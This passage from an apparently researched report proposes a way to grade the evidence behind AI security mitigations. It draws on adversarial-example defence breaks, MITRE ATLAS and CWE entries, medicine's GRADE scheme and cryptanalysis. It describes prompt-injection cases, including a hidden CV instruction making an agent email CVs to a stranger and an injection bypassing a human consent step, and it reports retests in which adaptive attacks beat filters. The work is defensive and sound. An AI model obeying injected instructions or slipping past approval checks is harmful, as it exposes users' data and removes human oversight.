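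By 2020, developers had largely accepted that they should test their defences adaptively. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimate that the share of defences with an adaptive test rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose 13 recent defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, although almost all of the developers had run adaptive tests.

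New attacks sharply reduced the accuracy of some defended classifiers. A classifier defended by k-Winners-Take-All had answered 50.0% of inputs correctly under attack, but the new attack reduced that to 0.16%. The underlying classifier did better without the defence. With another defence, built on error-correcting codes, accuracy fell from 57% to 5%.

Tramèr and colleagues took more care over selection than most. They required each defence to illustrate a different idea, and they reported on every defence they had initially selected, whatever the outcome. They also contacted the developers of all 13. One team didn't reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked. But the 13 were not a random sample. Carlini also worked on all four of these studies and on the 2025 retest of prompt defences, so the record partly reflects how good one small group of people is at breaking defences.

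The four defences marked "held" in the ATLAS count rest on the kind of evidence that the 13 defences had in 2020, an adaptive test by the developers. Tramèr and colleagues found that developers often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Nasr and colleagues made the same complaint about language model defences five years later.

The comparison has limits. Attackers of image classifiers usually had full access to the model and could make tiny numerical changes that have no real equivalent in text. Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, whereas language models now write many of them. The image record is a good reason to distrust developers' tests, but it doesn't estimate how many prompt defences will fail.

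### Distillation and feature squeezing in ATLAS

For image classifiers, ATLAS does name particular methods, so readers can check whether a listed method was broken. The entry on hardening predictive models (M0003) says techniques "may include adversarial training, robust model architectures, defensive distillation, and certified robustness methods". MITRE revised the entry on 31 July 2026, more than nine years after Carlini and Wagner published their break of defensive distillation.

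The term "defensive distillation" was probably added to the ATLAS entry between 29 October 2025 and the end of July 2026. In the November 2024 copy of ATLAS, the entry recommended "adversarial training or network distillation". PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that reproduces ATLAS entries, has the same older phrase alongside an entry that MITRE created on 29 October 2025. The older phrase presumably meant the same technique, in which case MITRE made the reference to a broken method clearer instead of removing it.

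The other methods in that sentence have much better records. Both defenses that survived in 2018 were based on adversarial training, and certified methods come with a mathematical proof that small enough changes can't alter the label. Readers who know the literature will pick one of those, but other readers can't tell from the entry that one of the four options failed completely.

MITRE handled the entry on input restoration (M0010) better. The 2024 version was one sentence about preprocessing data to undo an attacker's changes. The current version lists methods including compression, randomised transformations and feature squeezing. Feature squeezing simplifies an image, for example by reducing the number of colours, to try to remove small malicious changes.

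In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), Warren He and colleagues got past feature squeezing with attacks adapted to it. Tramèr and colleagues also circumvented 13 defences, including one that compressed each image. Their attack on that defence needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended classifier.

But after its list, MITRE tells readers to evaluate these methods "against adaptive adversaries that account for the preprocessing operation". Anyone who tests feature squeezing this way should find the problem before relying on the method. The entries on hardening, on combining several models (M0006) and on detecting adversarial inputs (M0015) have no such instruction, although Tramèr and colleagues broke defences of the last two kinds as well. MITRE could fix a lot by adding the instruction to those three entries.

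None of these entries belongs in the count for prompt-level attacks. MITRE now puts "Predictive AI" in their names, which makes it harder to mistake them for advice about chatbots.

### The case for listing broken controls

The compilers could reasonably reply that an entry lists options for a reader to consider, and that "may include" doesn't guarantee that any of them work. A broken control can also be useful. PIGuard counts as broken under the threshold used here, but it made the attacker in Nasr and colleagues' test work much harder. If MITRE deleted every entry that contained a broken defence, ATLAS would lose its entries on guardrails, guidelines and model alignment, and readers would be worse off.

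According to PID:one's *OWASP LLM01:2025*, OWASP had already accepted in its 2025 entry that there is probably no foolproof way to prevent prompt injection. PID:one sells rules for detecting injections and presents them as part of the layered defence that OWASP recommends. That may be fair, but being on OWASP's list doesn't show how well a control performs in tests.

MITRE's wording has improved too. The November 2024 copy described guardrails and guidelines only as controls for preventing undesired outputs. In the July 2026 versions, MITRE advises red-teaming both and updating them as attacks change. That month it also added a surprisingly demanding entry on AI red teams. It says testers should record the attacker's goals, knowledge and budget, set the criteria for success in advance, and use people who can adapt to the defences they meet. An organisation that followed this advice properly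 would produce the kind of evidence that this count lacks.

Each organisation has to do this work itself. If 1,000 companies install the same filter and follow MITRE's advice, they may run 1,000 separate tests, and ATLAS has no field for recording the results.

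## How other fields grade evidence

Medical guidelines usually grade the evidence behind each recommendation, so a doctor can tell a treatment backed by several large trials from one backed only by a committee's opinion. Cryptographers instead rely on years of public attempts to break an algorithm. Computer security researchers have tried rating controls by judgement and comparing what happened to companies that did and didn't use them.

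### How GRADE works

The best-known medical scheme is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the starting level depends on study design. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, start at high. Non-randomised studies start at low, because the people who get a treatment may differ from everyone else in ways nobody measured. For example, people who take a vitamin may live longer only because they also smoke less.

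Reviewers can then lower the rating for any of the five reasons in BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*:

- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies;
- imprecision, usually because the studies included too few people;
- inconsistency between the results of different studies;
- indirectness, when the patients, treatment or outcome differ from the ones the guideline is about;
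- publication bias, when studies with disappointing results may never have appeared.

They can raise a rating if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if any remaining differences between the groups would have made the treatment look worse than it is. For example, if doctors gave a drug mainly to their sickest patients and those patients still did better than the others, the drug probably helped.

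A certainty rating applies to one claim about one outcome. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats certainty as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a chosen threshold. The same trials might therefore give high certainty that a drug lowers blood pressure at all, but low certainty that the reduction is large enough to matter. Certainty can also differ between outcomes. If assessors know who took the drug, that knowledge may bias their judgement of patients' quality of life, but it will hardly affect their count of deaths.

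Reviewers still have to use judgement. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues describe three reviews that classed a study as having a high risk of bias after one, two and three flawed items respectively. They consider a threshold of one or two reasonable and anything higher questionable, but they also doubt that anyone will ever know how often a risk of bias produces an actual bias. GRADE helps by requiring reviewers to give a reason for each step, so someone who disagrees can dispute that step instead of the whole rating.

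### Weak evidence and strong recommendations

GRADE rates certainty about an effect separately from the strength of a recommendation. For example, when a patient taking warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, has a life-threatening bleed, doctors can give vitamin K or plasma to help the blood clot. The evidence that this saves lives is of low certainty, but a guideline may still strongly recommend it because the treatment is promising and the patient could die without it.

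A strong recommendation means that all or almost all informed people would choose the treatment, while a weak one means that their choices would vary. Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) advise making strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate, except in special circumstances like the warfarin case. But high certainty doesn't guarantee a strong recommendation. Even when it is well established that a cancer drug prolongs life and has serious side effects, patients may reasonably disagree about whether to take it.

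### How much heart advice rests on trials

Most recommendations in the main cardiology guidelines don't have strong evidence. These guidelines grade evidence on a simpler scale than GRADE. Level A means several randomised trials or one large one, level B means a single trial or non-randomised studies, and level C means expert opinion only. The guideline committee separately gives each recommendation a class, and class I means doctors should follow it.

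*Scientific evidence underlying the ACC/AHA clinical practice guidelines* (Tricoci, Allen and colleagues, 2009) counted the levels of evidence in US cardiology guidelines. *Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association* (Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues, 2019) repeated the count and included European guidelines. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* (Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) covered US and European guidelines published from 2013 to 2024.

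| Count | Guidelines | Recommendations | Level A | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricoci and colleagues, US | 16 | 2,711 | 314 (11.6%) | 1,246 (46.0%) |
| Fanaroff and colleagues, US | 26 | 2,930 | 248 (8.5%) | 1,217 (41.5%) |
| Fanaroff and colleagues, Europe | 25 | 3,399 | 484 (14.2%) | 1,862 (54.8%) |
| Gomes and colleagues, both | 76 | 10,923 | 1,535 (14.1%) | 5,023 (46.0%) |

Level A evidence is only a little more common among class I recommendations. In the US guidelines, 245 of 1,305 class I recommendations (18.8%) had it in the 2009 count and 180 of 1,272 (14.2%) in the 2019 count.

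The other 80% or more of class I advice is not necessarily bad, since some advice, such as asking about a patient's medical history, hardly needs a trial. The counts also give every recommendation equal weight, so a committee can lower its level A share by adding minor advice. Fanaroff and colleagues found that on 17 topics covered by both US and European guidelines, 7.5% of US recommendations and 13.3% of European ones had level A evidence, although the committees had similar studies to draw on. Part of that gap must come from how the committees divided up and labelled their advice.

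Newer guidelines rest less on opinion alone, but the share of recommendations at level A hasn't risen. Across 16 US guidelines that Fanaroff and colleagues could compare with earlier versions, the median share resting on opinion alone fell from 51.9% to 36.7%, while the median share at level A went from 11.7% to 9.0%.

An evidence level is also only as reliable as the search behind it. Gomes and colleagues found that 45 of 47 European guidelines didn't declare a systematic search for evidence. A committee that doesn't search systematically may miss trials that contradict its recommendations, and readers couldn't tell.

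Still, the levels do seem to be informative. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) followed 619 class I recommendations from 11 US heart guidelines into the next version. Committees kept 80.0%, downgraded or reversed 9.2% and dropped the rest. They kept 90.5% of the recommendations based on several randomised trials (level A), 81.0% of those based on one trial or non-randomised data, and 73.7% of those based on opinion. However, committees knew the levels when they revised the guidelines and may have been more reluctant to drop a level A recommendation, and a recommendation they kept could still be wrong.

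### When trials contradict standard practice

A medical reversal happens when a trial finds that an established practice is no better than a lesser or older one. For example, national guidelines recommended compression stockings to prevent blood clots in stroke patients, although few trials had tested them in people who had just had a stroke. In a 2009 trial of about 2,500 stroke patients, clots formed in 10.0% of those who wore thigh-length stockings and 10.5% of those who didn't. Adverse events affected 5% of those who wore the stockings and 1% of those who didn't.

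The rate of medical reversals depends heavily on the denominator. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) found 146 reversals in ten years of one leading journal. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 in cancer journals from 2009 to 2018.

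| Study | Reversals | Share of the wider set | Share of tests of established practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | 146 | 10.9% of 1,344 articles on medical practices | 40.2% of 363 |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 396 | 13.1% of 3,017 randomised trials | 24.1% of 1,644 |
| Cancer journals | 64 | 4.2% of 1,542 randomised trials | 12.9% of 495 |

The last column is the most informative, because a trial of a new drug can't reverse an established practice. But the 40.2% reversal rate can't be generalised to all of medicine, because researchers are more likely to run trials of practices they already doubt, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. Of the same 363 articles, 138 (38.0%) confirmed the established practice and 79 were inconclusive. Counts of broken AI defences have the same selection problem, but the retests behind them confirmed none of the defences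 they attacked.

Some of the reversals are also less certain than the word suggests. Herrera-Perez and colleagues include a trial of yearly mammograms for women in their forties, with almost 161,000 participants. The breast cancer death rate was 17% lower in the screening group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 34% lower to 4% higher, which is compatible with either a worthwhile benefit or none. A later systematic review concluded that any benefit was small at best, so the reversal may well be right, but this trial alone couldn't establish it. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals. For the others, the reviews were inconclusive or didn't exist.

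### Cryptography's years of public attack

Cryptographers test a cipher by publishing the design and inviting other experts to break it, often in a competition run by NIST, because they can't run a trial to find out whether it is secure. They come to trust designs that survive and discard those that fail, ideally before anyone depends on them. SIKE, a candidate for encryption that could resist quantum computers, had reached a late stage of one such competition when researchers broke it in an hour on a laptop.

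Cryptographers also attack weakened versions of a cipher to estimate the full version's safety margin. AES-128, a form of the encryption standard that NIST adopted in 2001, scrambles its input in ten rounds. The attacks described in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) work on a seven-round version. They also assume an attacker who can have 2¹⁰⁵ inputs of their choice encrypted, far more than is practical. Cryptographers deliberately assume such unrealistic advantages because if a cipher withstands an attacker who has them, users have less to fear from a real one.

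HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for checking who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) attributes it to an international team that included Leiden researchers. HAWK was meant to withstand quantum computers, and by July 2026 it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years and reached the third round of a NIST process.

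On 28 July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found with one researcher, who wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key for the small version, HAWK-256, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security, and short keys were much of its appeal.

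The reviewers were partly aware of the danger. Earlier work had proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain symmetry in the mathematical structure HAWK uses, but nobody had established whether that could be done. One of the AI agents working on the problem rejected the idea as infeasible before another made it work.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that the HAWK team confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after publication. Anthropic had shared the attack with the team in June, so they had more than a day to check it.

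HAWK survived two years of expert review, but people should infer much less from that now that a much more capable attacker has become available for $100,000. Surviving a review is evidence about the people and tools that took part, and it applies to future attackers only as far as they resemble those reviewers.

Such evidence goes out of date at different rates. At a similar cost, the same model made the best attack on seven-round AES 200 to 800 times faster, but the full ten-round cipher is still unbroken. Cryptographers have studied AES for 25 years, and many more of them have worked on it than on HAWK. A useful record of public attacks would therefore include when they took place, who made them and how hard the attackers tried.

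The HAWK result was also easier to check than the AES result. The HAWK attack runs from start to finish, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers a key. The AES attack requires too much computation to run, and two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct.

### Rating controls by reading about them

Computer security has no universally used equivalent of GRADE, but MITRE has tried rating some controls. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Methodology Overview* explains how to match a technology platform's security features to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of the techniques attackers use against ordinary computer systems. An assessor lists the features, reads the documentation and decides which techniques each feature addresses.

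For cloud platforms, the assessor also records whether the feature protects against the technique, detects it or helps people respond, and rates its effectiveness as minimal, partial or significant. The rating takes into account how well the feature can counter the technique, how often it runs and how accurate it is. A weekly scan would presumably rate lower than a continuous one.

This rubric would already improve on the ATLAS links, in which a log and a filter both simply "mitigate" prompt injection. But it estimates the size of an effect without rating how certain that estimate is. An assessor could call a control's effect significant after reading the vendor's manual, even if no one had tested the control by attacking it. Adding a certainty rating like GRADE's would give readers both pieces of information.

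### What happened to real companies

Woods and Seymour, in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), looked for evidence from real organisations that faced real attackers. To explain why a hypothetical test can mislead, they use an earlier study of Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme of basic security controls. The researchers in that study invented four company networks and picked 200 known software vulnerabilities at random. Of these, 137 could have affected the companies, and the controls at least partly mitigated 98.5% of those.

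Real attackers don't choose vulnerabilities at random, and only about 5% of vulnerabilities are ever exploited. The study also assumed that companies install security updates promptly, which many don't. The 98.5% figure is therefore probably much too optimistic. A static test of a prompt filter can be too optimistic for much the same reason.

Woods and Seymour found 18 studies that met their criteria, 11 from industry and seven from universities, and extracted 128 measured relationships between a control and an outcome. The studies were too different to average, so they looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top. First was reducing the attack surface, which means giving attackers fewer ways in, for example by closing unused network connections. Installing security updates quickly came second.

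The results for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, are more puzzling. In a Microsoft study of individual accounts, it reduced the risk of compromise by 99%. But when Marsh, an insurance broker, compared 11 controls across whole organisations, multi-factor authentication had the weakest association with fewer insurance claims. On Marsh's scale, where a higher number means a larger reduction in claims, it scored 1.44, while hardening systems against attack scored 5.58.

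Both results could be right. A company may require the second proof of identity for only some accounts, and an intruder needs only one way in. Marsh's customers may also face more determined attackers. In a Google study, authentication tied to a device stopped 94% of phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted attacks. A buyer who read only the 99% figure would have expected far too much from a company-wide rollout.

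GRADE starts observational studies at low certainty because of confounding, and comparisons between companies have the same problem. In one study, 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. A second login step has no obvious effect on whether a company can restore its files. More likely, companies that adopt it are also better run in other ways. Confounding can also make security measures look less effective than they are. Banks, for example, invest heavily in security but still suffer many attacks because they are attractive targets.

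Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has one. They contrast controls with vaccines, whose manufacture and dose are standardised. They also warn that vendors are unlikely to publish studies in which their products fail. This bias is less of a concern for the two top-ranked measures, which are mostly routine system administration and so hard to sell.

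### A disease doesn't study the treatment

An attacker who reads about a new filter can change the attack within hours, whereas publishing a trial of compression stockings doesn't change how blood clots form.

Most of GRADE's reasons for lowering a rating still apply to tests of AI defences. The evidence is indirect if a recruiter wants to stop commands hidden in CVs but has only a test of typed jailbreaks, and there is publication bias if a vendor publishes only its good results. GRADE's starting levels, which depend on study design, are much less useful. Randomisation deals with hidden differences between groups of patients, but someone testing a filter can avoid such differences by running the same attacks on the same model with the filter on and off. Even a flawless comparison using last year's attacks measures the filter's effect only on those attacks. A scheme that rated this test highly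 for its design would reward the kind of evidence that misled the developers of the broken defences.

Raising a rating for a large effect could do even more harm. In medicine, a huge effect is reassuring because hidden differences between patients are unlikely to explain all of it. In a static test of an AI defence, a large effect may only mean that the defence suits the attacks tested, and an attacker who notices will stop using them. Defensive distillation, for example, seemed to have a huge effect until a new attack on the image classifiers succeeded every time.

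Under GRADE, a study without a comparison group usually gives very low certainty about what a treatment does, but Guyatt and colleagues make an exception for harms that only the treatment can cause. In a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, 0.85 per 1,000 were in hospital with a perforated bowel within 30 days. Because this almost never happens spontaneously, the researchers could attribute it to the procedure without a control group. Similarly, if a hidden instruction makes a protected agent email every CV to a stranger, we know the defence failed without testing an unprotected agent. The comparison is needed only to measure how much the defence helps. In this respect, a demonstrated break is firmer evidence than a medical reversal that rests on failing to detect a benefit.

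Some of the threats that medicine studies also change over time. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, and researchers sometimes estimated how well a Covid vaccine worked against a specific strain. But viruses change by mutation and selection, while people attacking an AI system can read the evaluation of a defence and look for its weakest point. Evidence about a defence needs to include a description of the attacker, just as a vaccine estimate may name the strain, and it may need updating more often than medical evidence.

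Cryptography is the closer comparison because its tests involve intelligent opponents. But cryptographers attack a design that stays the same, so every failed attack on AES since 2001 adds to the evidence for the cipher people use today. An AI developer may replace a model within months, too soon for a safeguard trained into it to face two years of public attack. A permission check in ordinary software can stay the same through many changes of model, so evidence from attacks on it could accumulate for years.

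## Assigning a grade to a listed mitigation

A permission check and a safety-trained model go out of date at different speeds and fail against different attackers, so a grade for either needs to include an attacker and a date. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of flaws in software and hardware, already contains ratings that include neither. Its entry on prompt injection, *CWE-1427*, rates the effectiveness of cleaning up user input as "High", and that of building prompts so that the model can tell the user's text from the developer's as "Moderate". MITRE's *Schema Documentation* (2026) defines "High" as "frequently successful in eliminating the weakness entirely". MITRE cites no test for either rating.

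The "High" rating is reasonable for one of MITRE's own examples. The program takes a reference number such as CWE-77, so it can reject anything except "CWE-" followed by digits, which leaves no room for an injection. But the rating is far too high for the recruiter's CV screener, which has to accept ordinary prose, because no list of forbidden characters can separate a hidden instruction from a legitimate sentence.

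MITRE adds instructions telling a chatbot not to reveal a secret and concludes that they "significantly" mitigate the risk. In tests by Deep and colleagues, a chatbot with only security instructions failed in round 49. MITRE also suggests keeping secrets out of the prompt, which is better advice. The same entry lists guardrails and fine-tuning without a rating.

### What existing proposals grade

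No agreed scale exists for grading AI safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a shortage of shared metrics for how mature safeguards are and how well they work in practice. Several groups have proposed something close to a scale, but most of these proposals grade a whole product, company or audit instead of a single mitigation.

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating an effect from the evidence for it. It rates 40 capabilities of an AI agent, such as protecting secrets, from 0 to 3, and separately records the strength of the evidence, from documentation up to independent testing. The ratings place the agent at a level from 0 to 7, and it can't rise above level 2 until somebody has demonstrated its safety behaviours in actual runs. The Common Criteria, an older international standard for evaluating security products, also grades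 the rigour of an evaluation separately from the security functions a vendor claims.

When Naik and colleagues applied the scheme to 30 public agents, using only code and documentation, 17 reached level one and one reached level two. For the other 12, the language models acting as judges lacked the files they needed. Judging the same evidence again gave the same level for 27 of the 30. When the evidence changed, only 11 of 22 levels stayed the same. Two assessors may therefore disagree mainly because they read different things, which is a good reason to list the sources behind a grade. Naik and colleagues haven't yet validated their levels.

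Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, grade the audit instead of the safeguard. At the lowest of their four levels, which costs an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, auditors spend a few weeks testing a system and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At the next, which costs an estimated $1 million or more, they spend months, interview staff and check that the model they tested is the one customers use. The two highest levels aren't yet feasible. Auditing every mitigation in a catalogue would be too expensive, but Brundage and colleagues also list what an audit at each level would miss, and a catalogue could copy that at no cost.

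A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. That definition comes from the UK Ministry of Defence, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts it for AI. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how one might work for jailbreaks:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the danger.
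2. Paid attackers try to get answers, and the developer records how long each request takes them.
3. The developer adds the time that account bans would cost an attacker, which a separate team measures.
4. A model combines these times with estimates of how long real novices would persist, and gives an expected amount of harm.
5. The developer keeps testing after release, and fixes or restricts the system before the estimate crosses a limit set in advance.

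In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to cross the limit after someone found a universal jailbreak, so a developer who reacted within one month would be in time. They call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say the approach is hard to justify for harms that need only a few requests. The approach has the great advantage of ending in a decision. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* follows a similar sequence, which starts by stating what the safeguards must achieve and against whom.

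GRADE can also be adapted. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of ways to route work between AI models, applied GRADE's five reasons for lowering certainty to machine-learning studies. It rated the certainty of evidence for all its performance comparisons as low or very low. Those ratings may be right, but a scale on which everything scores badly can't help a buyer choose. A scheme for mitigations can partly avoid this problem by grading narrower claims, such as how well a filter stops a particular type of attacker, because the evidence is much better for some attackers than for others.

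### A proposed procedure

The procedure below is this report's own proposal, and nobody has validated it. The four levels of certainty come from GRADE, as does the rule that an assessor must give a reason for each step down.

1. Write the claim, with the named defence, its version, the attack, the outcome and the comparison.
2. Record the size and direction of the effect. This means the attack success rate with and without the defence, and the share of ordinary tasks completed with and without it.
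3. State the attacker. A casual attacker reuses known attacks and gives up after a few tries. A determined attacker knows how the defence works, learns from failures, and has hundreds of tries or can practise elsewhere.
4. Start at high certainty and lower it for the reasons in the table.
5. Add the date, and list the changes that would void the grade.

| Reason for lowering certainty | Levels lost |
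|---|---|
| The tests were static, but the claim is about a determined attacker | Two |
| The developers tested their own defence | One |
| The defence, attack, attacker or setting in the test differs from the claim | One or two |
| There were too few independent cases to rule out an unacceptable result | One |
| Results seem to be missing, especially bad ones | One |

A claim about casual attackers loses no levels for relying on a static test, as long as the test's attacks resemble those in use now, but a claim about determined attackers loses two, because static results have been so misleading. Under these rules, the 2% attack success rate that MetaSecAlign's developers reported would have lost two levels for the static test and one for self-testing, so it would have been rated very low certainty before outsiders broke the defence. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ would lose one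 level for self-testing, which leaves moderate certainty that it resists universal jailbreaks of the kind its testers tried. These examples illustrate the weights but don't validate them, since anyone choosing weights today already knows the results of the retests.

The deductions apply to claims that a defence works. A claim that a defence fails needs less evidence, because one verified break shows that a named defence can fail against that attacker. Extending that conclusion to a whole class of defences takes several breaks, or a good argument that they all share the same weakness.

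An assessor can also reach high certainty without an attack test if ordinary software enforces a narrow limit, such as "the agent cannot change this database". The assessor can inspect the settings and look for other ways the agent could change it, like the spare credentials in MATRA's imagined booking business. The claim has to stay narrow, because inspecting the database role provides no evidence that the agent's answers are honest.

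A calculation in Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) is useful for the deduction about few cases. Suppose an assessor can't decide whether a system fails 1% or 0.5% of the time. Each independent trial without a failure multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 0.99/0.995. The odds halve after 138 clean trials and fall to a tenth after 458. The recruiter's 300 blocked attempts would cut them to about 22% of their starting value. But if the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, even 520 clean trials leave the odds at 77% of their starting value, so a test large enough to assess the risk of a nuisance can be far too small to assess the risk of a catastrophe.

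Kaur also explains why a very successful attack can make a poor test. If an attack beats 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones, a single failed attempt cuts the odds that the system is weak to a ninth of what they were. If it beats 90% of weak systems and 85% of strong ones, a failed attempt only cuts those odds to two thirds. An assessor should want to know how the same attack did against other defences, which a list of attack success rates for one product doesn't show.

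### Five entries, graded

These grades are for indirect prompt injection against an agent, using the test results described earlier. Jailbreaks would need a separate table.

| Entry | Casual attacker | Determined attacker | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective instructions | Small reduction, low certainty | Doesn't stop the attack, high certainty | One fixed attack fell from 30% to 28% or 21%; two teams broke all four methods they tried |
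| Model-based filters | Reduction that varies by product, moderate certainty | Doesn't stop the attack, high certainty | The same attack fell from 30% to between 0% and 28%; adaptive attacks reached 71% to 94% |
| Safety training | Large reduction, moderate certainty | Doesn't stop the attack, high certainty; size of any reduction, low certainty | Plain injections fell from 56% to 12% in one study; an adaptive attack on another method reached 96% |
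| Least privilege | Large reduction, moderate certainty | Blocks the withheld actions, high certainty once someone has checked the settings; no effect on permitted actions | A tool filter cut attacks from 62.5% to 3.4%, and ordinary tasks from 86.0% to 34.5% |
| Human approval | Unknown, very low certainty | Unknown, very low certainty | None of the agent studies measured how often people refuse bad requests |

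The evidence that protective instructions work against casual attackers starts at high certainty, because the testers were independent and a fixed attack is the right kind of test for that claim. It drops one level because the main comparison used a single attack template, and another because it used only one model and the effect of an instruction can differ a lot between models. The final grade is low certainty of a small benefit. A developer may still reasonably add the instructions, since doing so takes almost no effort.

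Filters are the clearest example of a mitigation that works against some attacks but fails against others, which a single grade can't convey. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time but usually let the adaptive one through. We can therefore be very confident that PIGuard won't keep out a determined attacker, and fairly confident that it will stop many people who paste in an attack they found online.

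The weak point in the evidence on safety training is that it compares different models. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon resisted the strongest attacker far better than the other models. Better safety training may explain some of that gap, but the models also differ in nearly everything else. A developer could measure the training's effect by testing the same model before and after it, against an attacker that adapts to each version.

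Least privilege's certainty rating drops one level for casual attackers because some permission systems work much better than others. The tool filter did very well, but *Authority Is Not a String* found that agents under its task-by-task policies still carried out the attacker's action in nearly half of the runs. The high certainty in the other column applies only to actions the software actually withholds.

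Human approval has the lowest grade in the table, very low certainty, which means that its effectiveness is unknown. It may still be one of the best measures on the list. The little evidence available concerns the software that asks for approval. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a public list of vulnerabilities, includes an August 2026 record of a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools. Through this flaw, a prompt injection could bypass the consent step for running commands, so that no person had a chance to refuse.

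### An email agent, a filter and a read-only permission

Suppose a company has an agent that reads a shared inbox, summarises it and sends replies. The company can buy a filter, restrict the agent to reading and summarising, or do both. All of these inputs are assumptions:

- Casual attackers send 100 injections a year. Ten fool the agent without a filter, and two fool it with one.
- A determined attacker runs one campaign a year, which succeeds 95% of the time without a filter and 80% of the time with one.
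- If the agent can send email, a successful casual attack costs $5,000 and a successful campaign $200,000. If it can only read, an attacker can still distort its summaries, which costs $200 or $10,000.
- The filter costs $5,000 a year, including the trouble caused by wrongly blocked mail. Read-only access costs $30,000, because staff have to write and send the replies.

The expected harm is the number of successful attacks multiplied by the cost of each.

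| Choice | Harm from casual attackers | Harm from determined attackers | Cost of the measures | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $50,000 | $190,000 | $0 | $240,000 |
| Filter | $10,000 | $160,000 | $5,000 | $175,000 |
| Read-only | $2,000 | $9,500 | $30,000 | $41,500 |
| Both | $400 | $8,000 | $35,000 | $43,400 |

Read-only access alone is the cheapest choice. If the company faced only casual attackers, the filter alone would be cheapest, at $15,000 a year compared with $32,000 for read-only access. The filter works well against those attackers, preventing four fifths of the harm they cause. Read-only access becomes cheaper than the filter once determined attackers mount more than about one campaign every nine years.

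The company can decide without a precise figure for the filter. With one campaign a year, the filter alone would be a better choice than read-only access only if it kept the campaign's chance of success below about 13%. The filter could be much better than any that Nasr and colleagues retested and still miss that threshold. The assumed $30,000 of staff time deserves more scrutiny, and the company can measure it itself.

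So far we have assumed that the permission works perfectly. Suppose instead that 5% of the injections that fool the agent use a route the permission doesn't cover, such as a calendar tool that can send invitations to outsiders, and do as much damage as if the agent could send email. The yearly total with read-only access alone is then $52,925. If the filter catches these injections as often as any others, adding it lowers the total to $51,480, so it saves more than it costs.

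But the filter's developers may have trained it only on email attacks, in which case it could miss every calendar attack and still have the same overall miss rate. The total with both layers would then be $54,825, and the filter would lose the company $1,900 a year. Of the casual injections that would otherwise succeed, 1% get past both layers if the layers' errors are independent (20% × 5%), and 5% do if the errors coincide.

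Two layers tend to fail together when the people who built them overlooked the same thing, or when one fault disables both. A determined attacker makes joint failure more likely by searching for whatever gets past both layers. The company can measure this better by testing the layers together and counting the damage than by multiplying figures from separate tests.

### Would grading delay useful action?

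*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before regulating can leave serious risks unaddressed. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation, and AI companies could do the same. The available evidence is also skewed, because researchers study what is easy to measure and companies choose what to disclose.

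Their paper is mostly about evidence that risks exist, but the same worry applies to mitigations. A manager who didn't want to pay for human approval could quote the "very low" in the table above and leave out the explanation.

A catalogue should keep the grade separate from the recommendation, as GRADE does. A company should often adopt a measure with low-certainty evidence if it is cheap and easy to undo and the possible harm is serious. Because the certainty is low, the company should also test the measure while using it and avoid relying on it alone. Printing the recommendation next to the grade can make it harder for a manager to use a low grade as an excuse to reject the measure.

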